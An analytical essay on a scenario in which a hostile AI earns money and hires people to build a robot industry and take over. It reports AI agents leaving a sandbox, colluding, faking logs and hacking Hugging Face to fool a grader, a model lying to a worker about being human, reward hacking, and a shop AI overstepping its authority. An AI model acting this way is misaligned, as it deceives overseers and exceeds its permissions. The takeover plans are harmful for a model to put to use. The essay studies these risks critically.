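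The sample was also weak. The respondents were Twitter users who saw the thread and chose to answer, and the author calls them unique and biased and makes no claim about the general public. Each step had its own poll, so the author could not track one person's answers across the steps and had to infer the correlation from the totals. Some people may have stopped partway through or understood a question differently than the author intended. The small gap between 43.7 and 48.6 per cent is therefore very weak evidence about which side has more support. It is better evidence that rival AIs were a sticking point for people who had accepted that the AI could get money and hire workers.

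## The assumption of a hostile and far more capable mind

The people who voted on the ten-step plan had to accept from the start that the AI was hostile and smarter than any human. Both assumptions are allowed in a thought experiment, but they are vague. Several motives would count as hostile, and they would lead to different plans. "Smarter" could describe anything from a very fast office worker to a mind that nobody could resist.

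### Hatred, indifference and orders

An AI might want people dead as an end in itself. It might not care about people, but need things they own or are made of. Or a person might have given it a murderous goal.

Writers on AI risk mostly worry about an AI that is indifferent to people. Their usual example is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom described in 2003. In it, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's metal, factories and electricity, and gets rid of people because they might switch it off. Pistono and Yampolskiy's *Unethical Research* (2016) also argues that an AI doesn't have to be against us to do great harm, only neutral to our needs.

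Most of their paper is about people who would make a dangerous AI on purpose. They list eleven kinds, including armies, governments, criminals, doomsday cults, depressed people who want an AI to kill them, and people so sure that AI is harmless that they skip the precautions to prove it. Most of these want to gain power, make money or win an argument, and would be horrified by human extinction, though the cults are an exception.

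The assumption of hostility is easier to accept if someone builds a hostile AI on purpose, because it then needs no theory about how training might go wrong by accident. But a cult that wanted a reliably murderous superintelligence would have to give it a lasting goal, and nobody knows how to do that, whether the goal is good or bad. Pistono and Yampolskiy make a more plausible claim when they say that ignoring the usual safety advice would often be enough to produce a dangerous AI.

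The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that it is so hard to make an AI behave well. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, he points out that an AI could hardly be a master manipulator without understanding what people consider moral. He sees no great technical difficulty in getting an AI that understands morality to behave morally. He suggests telling it to do nothing that most of a chosen group of admirable people would have seriously disapproved of. The people should be dead, so that the AI can't manipulate them. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that an AI could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. That seems right, though it doesn't show that this would usually happen.

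### Why power is useful for most goals

The argument that links harmless goals to dangerous behaviour is called instrumental convergence. Whatever an AI is trying to do, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, has money and computing power, and can't be stopped. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody told it to. Steve Omohundro, another AI researcher, lists self-protection, self-improvement and resource acquisition among the "basic AI drives". He adds that an AI might hire outside agents to get around its own limits, as it does in the third step of the hired-humans scenario.

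Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, imagined an AI that takes over all the Earth's resources to build computers because someone has asked it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. An AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis in November 2026 without using up the Earth's resources, so a very hard task need not take unlimited resources. This doesn't refute Minsky, whose AI had a single unlimited goal and the means to seize a planet.

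The argument claims that power would help with most goals, which is nearly always true. It also claims that an AI with such a goal would seek power, but that depends on what sort of goal it has and how it pursues it. For example, taking over the world makes no sense as a way to get a cup of coffee. Bostrom answers that even a modest goal might have no natural stopping point. An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips could never be certain that it had counted correctly, so it might use up the world's resources on checking. That would follow only if the AI cared about nothing else and thought any improvement in its chances, however tiny, was worth any sacrifice.

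### Amodei's objection

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, centres his criticism on this hidden assumption. In the version of the argument he describes, developers train an AI on many different tasks, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs. Gaining power helps with all of them, so the AI learns to seek power in general, and then does so in the real world at our expense. Amodei thinks some people mistake this vague argument about incentives for proof. The argument assumes that an AI pursues "a single, coherent, narrow goal" and chooses its actions purely by their results.

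According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers find that a language model picks up many humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", when it first learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Later training seems mostly to select among these rather than install a new goal. It can also teach a model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

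Training an AI can have strange results that don't follow from the claim that power is useful. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told the company's model, Claude, not to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then began to misbehave in other ways, as though it had decided it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling it to cheat whenever it could, because cheating then no longer implied anything about its character.

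Amodei still has a more moderate worry. AI models develop many kinds of odd behaviour, and he expects some of it to be coherent and persistent, and some of that to be destructive. A model might have read too many stories about AIs that rebel. It might conclude that humanity deserves to die for the way it treats animals, or that it is playing a video game whose aim is to eliminate the other players. It might have a violent or paranoid personality. He denies that general principles make any of this inevitable, or even probable, but considers it a real risk.

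Amodei's examples make the scenario's hostile AI a little more believable. The paperclip maximiser kills people because they are in the way, but several of his imaginary AIs aim to kill people, as the thought experiment assumes. He gives no figure for how likely such AIs are. His argument is also hard to test, because it says many strange things can go wrong, and almost any future misbehaviour would fit that.

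### What changes if the AI is indifferent

The early steps of the scenario would be much the same whatever the AI's motive. An AI trying to make paperclips would need money, workers and robots just as much as one trying to kill everyone. If a person gave the AI its goal, that person could also supply a bank account and sign a lease.

Self-sufficiency matters more to the indifferent AI than to a purely malevolent one. The indifferent AI wants to go on making paperclips, so it can't kill the people who run the power stations until robots can take over. An AI that wanted only human deaths, and didn't care about its own survival, would need to last only until nobody was left. A malevolent AI would need the long middle part of the story, in which the AI builds up a robot industry, only if it also wanted to survive or couldn't kill everyone without robots.

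The AI's motive matters most once few people are left. An indifferent AI has a reason to remove people who could switch it off or who occupy land it wants, but that reason weakens as people become fewer and more helpless. A few hundred survivors on a remote island would be no threat to it. They might still die if it changed the climate or covered the island in machinery, but it might also ignore them, or find it easier to trade with people than to fight them. A malevolent AI would search for the survivors. An AI acting on orders would normally have to spare at least the person who gave them, unless that person belonged to a doomsday cult.

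So the argument from indifference, the most popular explanation of why an AI would turn on us, only partly supports the claim that it would kill everyone. It is a much stronger argument that an AI would disempower us.

### What being smarter would buy

A superintelligence would not automatically have the power to do things in the world. That depends on what its extra intelligence consists of.

Speed is the easiest part of the assumption to quantify. MIRI cites Bostrom's estimate that a mind running on computer hardware could be at least a million times faster than a brain, because transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire and light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals. At that speed, AI scientists could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 100 times human speed would give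 them between 2.5 and 25 years in the same three months. A 25-year lead would still be a great advantage in business or war, but people have overcome longer leads.

An AI that can be copied could be numerous as well as fast, as in Karnofsky's version, which has hundreds of millions of AIs. Breadth of expertise may be just as useful for this plan. A secret robot factory needs lawyers, accountants, engineers and managers, and a human conspirator would have to recruit them and hope none of them talked. Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and such an AI could do all the office jobs itself.

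Planning is harder to judge. Amodei describes an AI that can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, but the hired-humans scenario may take years. A plan that long depends on many facts that the AI can learn only by waiting, however fast it thinks, such as whether a supplier delivers or a new manager gets suspicious.

### Davis's elephant

Davis objects that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom's evidence is that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans great power over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase during the earlier evolution leading up to humans had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis suggests they might be more like an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't control how mice live.

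He is also unimpressed by speed, because "all that running faster does is to save you time". If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long.

MIRI answers that saving time is what makes a fast AI dangerous. This is a good reply, because a defence doesn't protect people if they work it out too late. MIRI also doubts that animals are a useful guide. Evolution would have had great difficulty producing a brain that was a million times faster or could copy itself, so we can infer little about what such a mind could do from the fact that no animal has one. And an AI wouldn't have to be all-powerful to dominate humans, just as humans dominate chimpanzees despite the many limits on human power.

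Another of MIRI's examples is less convincing. In it, someone travels a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and MIRI suggests that this person could become dominant. A purely virtual AI would have only the knowledge, and would have to get people to build everything. MIRI concedes in a footnote that the need to build equipment could limit an AI more than its thinking speed does.

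There is also some doubt about what made humans powerful. In the reading group's discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one commenter suggests that the key may have been our ability to pass on knowledge, not general intelligence. Another commenter points out that people 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as ours but far less power. Someone replies that those people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

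If culture explains human success, raw intelligence matters less than Bostrom thought, as Davis argues. That isn't very reassuring here, because an AI that has learned from a large share of everything people have written starts with our culture, and its copies could share what they learn much faster than people can. It would lack the knowledge that nobody writes down, such as how to get an unreliable machine working again, but it could hire people who have it.

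Davis shows that a smarter AI isn't unstoppable by definition, but MIRI shows that the comparison between elephants and mice doesn't prove it could be stopped. That leaves the practical question of what a very capable AI could do with money and workers.

### Gans's self-restraining AI

Several versions of the scenario have the AI make itself, or a successor, much more capable before it acts. The economist Joshua Gans argues that it might decide not to. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a model of a "jungle" economy, where the strong simply take what they want from the weak. The model ranks people by strength from 0 to 1. The AI starts at strength 0, wants paperclips, and can spend resources to become stronger. If it reaches strength *y*, it can take everything that weaker people own, so it chooses *y* to make this difference as large as possible:

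resources owned by everyone weaker than *y* − cost of reaching strength *y*

The AI keeps getting stronger as long as the next person up the ranking owns more than it costs to overtake them. If that is true all the way to the top, the AI ends up with everything. It must also fund each increase in strength from what it has already taken, so the first increase must be free. Gans notes that philosophers usually get the AI started by having it persuade people or trade with them. In the hired-humans scenario, online earnings get it started.

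Gans adds two assumptions to this economic version of the usual disaster. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power takes an AI that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI then has the same problem that its makers had with it, because switching on a power-seeking AI would create something stronger than itself with a different goal. The new AI would keep all the resources to gain more power, leaving the paperclip AI with no paperclips instead of some. A superintelligence would foresee this and leave the power-seeker switched off. It would still use research AIs, which couldn't take anything from it, and would get its resources by voluntary trade.

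Gans raises two objections to his own argument. The first is that a superintelligence might do what we can't, and write its successor's goals so precisely that the successor would hand over the resources. He doubts this, because the successor could never be sure that its job was finished and might keep gathering power just in case. The second, more serious objection is that if an AI can improve itself directly and keep its original goal, it never has to trust a successor, and the original danger returns. He says his paper can't settle whether an AI could do this.

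The model is most relevant to Bostrom's version of the scenario, in which the AI redesigns itself until it is far beyond human level. It hardly applies to the ten-step plan, whose AI can't improve its own design. It also doesn't apply to exact copies, provided they really share the original's goal, because Gans's control problem arises only when the two AIs have different goals. It might apply to the robots, because an AI that put a separate, specialised AI in charge of its robot workforce would hand over all its physical power, and might have good reason to hesitate.

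Gans also assumes that people can't join forces, which makes the AI's conquest look easier than it would be. Readers who find his self-restraining AI implausible therefore shouldn't treat the first half of the model as a prediction either.

### How capable are the systems of late 2026?

Current AI systems already exceed most people's expectations in some fields. An AI that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis is better at mathematics than nearly everyone alive. But the scenario requires an AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly everything, and evidence suggests that current systems are much less capable at ordinary office work.

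The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could replace its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that people at Epoch do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. In an earlier attempt by a colleague, Anson Ho, AI failed every task.

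In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work. These would be serious faults in an AI that had to run a secret company for years. However, the test covers only one small research group's work, and scores may soon change.

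AI abilities are also uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. This fits Davis's complaint that intelligence is not a single quantity. An AI wouldn't have to be superhuman at everything to be dangerous, but the hired-humans plan requires so many skills that one serious weakness could ruin it.

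### How do they behave?

The best recent evidence about motives comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The agents (copies of a model that work through tasks on their own) were supposed to work separately and without the internet. Many got online anyway, exchanged messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

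Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents contacted one another and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent had faked part of the record of its actions.

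The agents did all this to pass a test. Most had already got the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated marker would check their methods. Cotra says most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the marker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the marker made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. Impossible tasks seem to have made things worse. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took the incident as a sign of how aggressively AI agents may pursue the objectives people give them.

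The incident supports the argument that power is useful for most goals. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting passwords that might be useful to the group. Nobody had told them to, and the original goal was only to do well in a test.

It also supports Amodei's view that AI systems don't pursue one coherent goal. OpenAI describes agents that got in each other's way and picked up new aims from one another's messages. Some refused to take part on ethical grounds. One agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent told it to. This is a small example of the gap MIRI described between understanding morality and acting on it.

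Neither OpenAI nor Cotra describes any agent that set out to hurt people. Cotra says the agents weren't playing a long game or trying very hard to hide from humans. She thinks agents that cared about fooling human investigators could easily have hidden much more. She is still alarmed, and feels that the incident is more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Her "halfway" is a judgement based mostly on scale, cooperation and deceit, and the agents had come no closer to wanting to kill anyone.

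The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the circumstances. The tests ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A lasting hostile aim presumably wouldn't disappear so easily. But good behaviour in a test may be just as fragile. Amodei reports that a model behaved worse when Anthropic's researchers altered it to believe nobody was testing it.

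Newer models may be better behaved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other leading model in a comparison that used tasks chosen to provoke misconduct. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result doesn't mean that Astra caused none. If only one copy in 10,000 went wrong, a million copies would still include a hundred bad ones. Those hundred would resemble the AI in the thought experiment only if they went wrong in the same direction and stayed that way for years. A test that lasts hours or days can't show whether they would.

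## Earning money and paying people without a body

An AI that can act only through the internet has to pay for anything it can't do itself, so earning money and hiring people are its first practical obstacles. They are also the easiest parts of the scenario to study, because companies have already let AI agents run shops, attempt freelance projects and advertise jobs for people.

### Where the money would come from

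Writers on the scenario usually suggest that the AI could get money through online work, trading, inventions or theft. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky imagines AIs as skilled as unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders (who use mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell). He thinks enough of them, each earning well, might build a "virtual economy" as large as ours or larger.

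Each of these sources has a drawback. Online work brings in only as much as clients want to spend. Trading needs money to start with, and it is profitable only while other traders get prices wrong. An invention earns little until somebody tests it, makes it and sells it. Theft could bring in a fortune overnight, but the AI would have to keep spending for years on conspicuous things like factories while the victim tried to recover the money.

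Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, is the usual example of someone getting rich through the internet alone. *Superintelligence FAQ* treats Nakamoto's fortune as a lower bound on what a superintelligent programmer could achieve, since Nakamoto was not superintelligent. But a lower bound should be based on what a skilled person can normally expect, and Nakamoto was among the luckiest people on record. People have launched thousands of digital currencies since then, and very few of them have become billionaires that way. A superintelligence might be able to do the same at will, but Nakamoto's success is not evidence that it could.

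Nakamoto's fortune also took years to grow, and it grew because many other people chose to use, trade and promote Bitcoin. It was largely wealth on paper, since the coins usually attributed to Nakamoto sat untouched for years and selling them all at once would have pushed down the price. Nakamoto's case shows that a person can become extremely rich without anyone knowing who they are, but nobody has shown that such a person could then spend the money on land, machinery and wages and stay unknown.

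### Twenty doublings

How quickly an AI could get rich depends much more on its rate of growth than on its starting money. Suppose it has $10,000 and wants $10 billion, which is a million times as much. Doubling ten times multiplies a sum by about a thousand, so the AI needs about 20 doublings:

number of doublings = log₂($10 billion ÷ $10,000) = log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9

| Rate of growth | Time to turn $10,000 into $10 billion |
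|---|---|
| Doubling every eight hours | Just under 7 days |
| Doubling every month | 20 months |
| Doubling every year | 20 years |
| 7 per cent a year | 204 years |

The fastest rate comes from Tegmark's story of the Omega Team, and the slowest is roughly what a long-term investor might hope to earn from shares. Starting with more money helps less than one might expect. With $1 million instead of $10,000, the AI would still need 13 doublings, which would take 136 years at 7 per cent a year.

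The thought experiment therefore needs an AI that can keep growing its money extraordinarily fast. Small sums sometimes double in a month, but that rate rarely lasts. After 20 monthly doublings the AI would have its $10 billion, and after another ten it would have about $10 trillion, so growth has to slow at some point.

The AI's earnings growth slows mostly because each market opportunity can yield only so much money. Suppose the AI finds a gap in a market that lets it double its money every month, but nobody can take more than $1 million a month from that gap. The AI gets from $10,000 to $1 million in about seven months. At $1 million a month, the rest of the $10 billion would take more than 800 years. Exploiting the same gap more cleverly would not help, so the AI would have to keep finding bigger ones. Tegmark's Omegas do this when they move from small online jobs into films, and at $100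 million a day, they need only 100 days to make $10 billion. Most of the speed in Tegmark's story comes from a new business that succeeds on a scale few real companies have matched.

Freelance work alone would bring in far too little money. The projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a test that uses real freelance jobs, are worth about $633 on average. At that price, an AI would have to complete nearly 16 million of them to earn $10 billion. The data company Vollna analysed a little over 2.2 million projects posted in 2025 on Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. An AI that won every one of those projects at the same average price would make about $1.4 billion, and it could not do so without attracting attention.

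### Competing with other AIs

A hostile AI would also have to compete for work with many obedient AIs. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a study of how AI has affected human freelancers, by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. The study covered 49,610 people and more than two million contracts on Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7 per cent after ChatGPT appeared. A freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting who would get hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

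An AI with no history or qualifications would presumably find it easier to get work from clients who care less about them. But it would get that work by charging low prices, and it would be competing in a market where anyone can rent a capable AI.

Prices for AI-related work are consistent with this. Huxiu reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 per cent in the year to early 2026, while average income per contract fell by 13 per cent. Together those figures imply that clients' total spending rose by about 65 per cent (1.9 × 0.87 ≈ 1.65). *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI and Upwork, however, reports larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies profit from such work, but the findings may differ simply because they describe different projects, since a client can pay less for a picture and more for complicated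 software.

A superintelligence could presumably do work that no other AI could, and charge a high price for it. It would still need customers who wanted that work and could tell that it was good. It might instead raise the money from investors, as ordinary technology companies do, and skip most of the 20 doublings, although investors usually want to meet the founders.

### Who owns the money

An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't own a company, sign a lease in its own name or sue a customer who refuses to pay. Banks and many online platforms also check their customers' identities. A person or company normally has the legal right to whatever an AI earns. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, notes that an AI agent that hires people is usually working for a company or a developer.

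Some writers answer this by giving the AI human helpers. Karnofsky's allies own the property on paper, and Tegmark's Omegas set up the companies themselves. But a court would treat the owner on paper as the real owner. Someone who holds $10 billion for an AI could keep it, and the AI would have no legal way to get it back.

The AI could make loyalty profitable. A person who receives a tenth of a rapidly growing fortune has good reason to leave the rest alone, because next year's tenth will be worth more. That reason weakens if growth slows or the AI starts spending the fortune on robots. It also doesn't protect the arrangement if the owner dies or divorces, or if a tax inspector asks how the business works.

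Perhaps a company could run with nobody inside who understood it. According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned some forty years ago that a company could gradually lose all its people without outsiders noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. Such a company would suit the AI in the scenario. In most countries, though, a company must name real people as its directors or owners, and those people can be curious, greedy or frightened. This requirement is a weak barrier if the AI finds one cooperative person, but until it does, it has no safe place to keep the money.

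### Can current agents do paid work?

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of whether an AI could earn a living online. Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety built it by collecting projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and keeping 240 of the projects, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects had taken people an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5. Each comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The share of projects that pass is called the "automation rate".

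The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the test first appeared. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent. More recent scores from Scale Labs are 21.25 per cent for Opus 5.5, 20.83 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 17.92 per cent for Fable 5.1. The top two differ by one project out of 240. The best agents can now do about one in five of the test's jobs to a professional standard.

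Whether that is enough to make money depends on the cost of failure. Suppose clients pay the average price for work they accept and nothing for the rest. For Fable 5, this gives:

income per attempt = chance of acceptance × price = 0.158 × $633 ≈ $100

The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. Fable 5 would lose money if it spent the full amount every time, and would make a profit if it spent less than $100. At a 21.25 per cent success rate, the break-even cost rises to about $134. An agent that chose the jobs it was good at would do better than this, but it would also get bad reviews if it disappointed four clients in five.

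Some of the failures would be a particular problem for an AI that managed others. Asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture to go with it. The researchers also had an AI judge the projects. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges passed 6.25 per cent. An AI that can't recognise bad work would have trouble supervising either people or copies of itself.

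The index leaves out physical labour, any job that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this and two other tests to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do whole jobs. An AI running its own business would also have to find clients, agree on prices, chase late payments and notice when a client wanted something other than what the brief described.

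### An AI shopkeeper

Anthropic tested some of those other skills in *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment run with the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs. A version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business.

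Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes Claudius running the shop much better. Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius a web browser, a customer database and an inventory that showed what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was one of the most useful changes. Weekly losses mostly disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

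Adding another AI as a manager helped less. The "CEO", named Seymour Cash, cut discounts by about 80 per cent, but it tripled refunds and approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. In one message it reported $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. Manager and shopkeeper also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic's explanation is that the two shared the same blind spots because they were the same underlying model. If so, in versions of the scenario where one AI runs a company of its own copies, the copies would trust one another but might all miss the same mistake.

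People still did a great deal. Claudius could not pay suppliers, so a human had to approve every purchase. Andon Labs built the equipment, and people stocked the fridges and delivered the goods. They also stepped in when the AI made mistakes. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. When another employee persuaded Claudius that someone named Mihir had been elected CEO, the people overseeing the project had to take back control.

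Claudius also tried to hire someone. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius asked that employee to become its security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Nobody had told it that it could employ people, and it backed down when another employee pointed this out. The incident is trivial, but it is a small example of the scenario's third step, because an AI running a business tried to hire a person to deal with a physical problem.

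Most of the customers worked for Anthropic, which made the AI. Many of them tried to trick it, which made the shop unusually hard to run in some ways, but the friendly staff made it unusually easy in others. Anthropic suspects that many of the errors came from training the models to be helpful, which made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. A hostile AI might not have that weakness, but it would also have to manage without friendly staff.

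### Dividing up the job

An AI with $10 billion could pay 10,000 people $50,000 a year for 20 years, but it would have nothing left for buildings, materials or machines. It would still have to get those people to build something whose final use would horrify them.

The AI could give each person a small part of the work. To make a robot arm, one firm might cut the metal parts and another might make the circuit boards. A courier would collect them, and a technician would assemble them by following instructions. None of them would need to know about the others' customers or the AI's plans. Ordinary supply chains already work like this, and someone who makes bolts seldom knows which machines they end up in.

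Screening individual jobs is a poor defence against such a plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, argues that marketplaces where agents hire people need filters that check combinations of harmless-looking steps. This is difficult for a marketplace that sees only some of the steps.

But dividing a job also makes it harder to do well. A machinist who knows what a part is for may notice that it won't fit or suggest a cheaper way to make it, while one who has only a drawing will make what it shows. The less the workers know, the more the AI has to get right in advance, and the more money it loses to mistakes they couldn't catch. Someone also has to assemble the pieces and will see what they form together.

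For most of this plan, though, the AI would have little reason to hide the task. Building robots is legal and fashionable, so a robotics company could tell its engineers exactly what they were making and let them use all their skill. The AI would only have to hide that it controlled the company and what it planned to do once it no longer needed the workers. Many people know very little about the owners of the firm that employs them, and almost nobody asks what the owners intend to do in ten years. This makes the hiring step more believable than the usual picture of strangers running errands they don't understand. It also means the AI needs a real company, with managers, premises and accounts, rather than a list of odd jobs.

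### Working for a stranger

People have long taken orders from employers they never meet. A wage, a contract and a reasonable expectation of getting paid are usually enough to persuade them. Online platforms have made this easier by handling payment and showing each side the other's reviews.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an AI agent that can hire people through such platforms gains all of a human's physical abilities, such as driving a car or moving objects. It also suggests that both the AI and the person it hires might count as agents under the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, with tasks passed down a chain of command. The paper is right that an AI doesn't need a body to get a parcel moved across town, but "all" is too strong. An employer has to explain the task, pay for it, wait, and rely on the worker to do it, which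 gives less control than people have over their own hands.

Since February 2026, a website called RentAHuman has let AI agents hire people directly. It lists more than 787,000 profiles of people available for work and says it covers over 100 countries. These listings suggest a very large supply of willing workers, but demand from AIs is much harder to measure.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 job listings publicly visible on 20 February, about two weeks after the site opened. About a third of them, 99, came through channels meant for software instead of the ordinary web page. People can use those channels too, and software can operate a web page, so the number of automated listings could be higher or lower than 99. Some accounts behaved like machines. One posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart.

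A few of the listings look like early steps in the scenario. One account, apparently an AI agent, offered $90 for a 3D designer to draw up the shell of a robot companion, with precise dimensions and places for the screws and camera. The account wrote, "I need a body," and 31 people applied. Another account asked for someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Mehta and Deshkumar think the designer listing is consistent with an AI acting by itself, but they can't rule out a person behind it, and a joke listing would look much the same.

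Few of the 12,049 advertised places seem to have been filled. The study's figures differ slightly, but all are below 3 per cent. One of the researchers applied for a small task, completed it, and was neither accepted nor paid. A reporter also earned nothing, according to the headline of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

By October the site looked even less like a place where machines employ people. Its founder, Alexander Liteplo, says in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed 779 listings and found 676 labelled as coming from a human, 72 from an AI agent and 31 from something else. YeckehZaare points out that the labels are unreliable. In February, the site had labelled 300 of the 303 listings "human", including every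 one that came through the channels for software. Nobody can tell from them whether AI employers are becoming more or less common there.

Still, some people did accept odd jobs from strangers. In Porto, somebody earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason. In Budapest, somebody earned $70 for holding up a sign for two hours that read "An AI hired me for this job". An artist named Peter Weiler had placed that offer as an experiment. However, walking in circles is harmless, and a person who will do it for a stranger without being told why may not spend two years building a factory on the same terms.

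| Evidence | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index (Scale Labs) | Completed about one project in five to a professional standard | Chose the projects, supplied files, software and a budget, and judged the results |
| Project Vend (Anthropic) | Found suppliers, set prices, dealt with customers, offered someone a job | Approved purchases, stocked shelves, delivered goods, settled disputes |
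| RentAHuman (Mehta and Deshkumar; Pérez Colomé) | Posted some of the listings, perhaps without supervision | Built the site, posted most listings, did all the physical work |

In all of these cases, people set up the bank accounts, the legal arrangements and the business before the AI began. The AIs did separate parts of the work of earning money and employing people, with varying success, and people provided the rest. In none of the cases did an AI start with nothing, earn money and then use it to employ people.

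### Workers who refuse, cheat or ask questions

Some hired people will refuse a strange request. This hardly matters for simple tasks, because if half of the applicants refuse, the AI can ask twice as many. But only a few dozen people in the country may know how to set up a particular machine, and a refusal from one of them could delay the whole project.

Some workers will take the money and do the work badly, or not at all. An AI with no body has to judge the results from photographs, videos and messages, which the worker may have produced. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists checking workers' evidence without intrusive surveillance as an unsolved problem for marketplaces like RentAHuman. Claudius believed an employee who said that a whole department had voted a certain way. A superintelligence would be far harder to fool, but it could still examine only what people chose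 to send it.

The AI could pay a second person to inspect the work of the first. If one inspector in ten would pass bad work, out of laziness or for a bribe, two inspectors who had never met would both pass it about one time in a hundred. But people on a building site get to know each other, and if the two inspectors were friends, or the same foreman had recruited both, the figure could be much closer to one in ten.

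Workers also ask questions. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it was a person with poor eyesight. People had arranged much of that test, and today's models write far more convincingly. But workers on a long project will ask harder questions. An engineer will want to know why the owner never visits, and an accountant will want to know who the owner is. Workers also talk to their families and to journalists, and each additional person who knows something makes a leak more likely.

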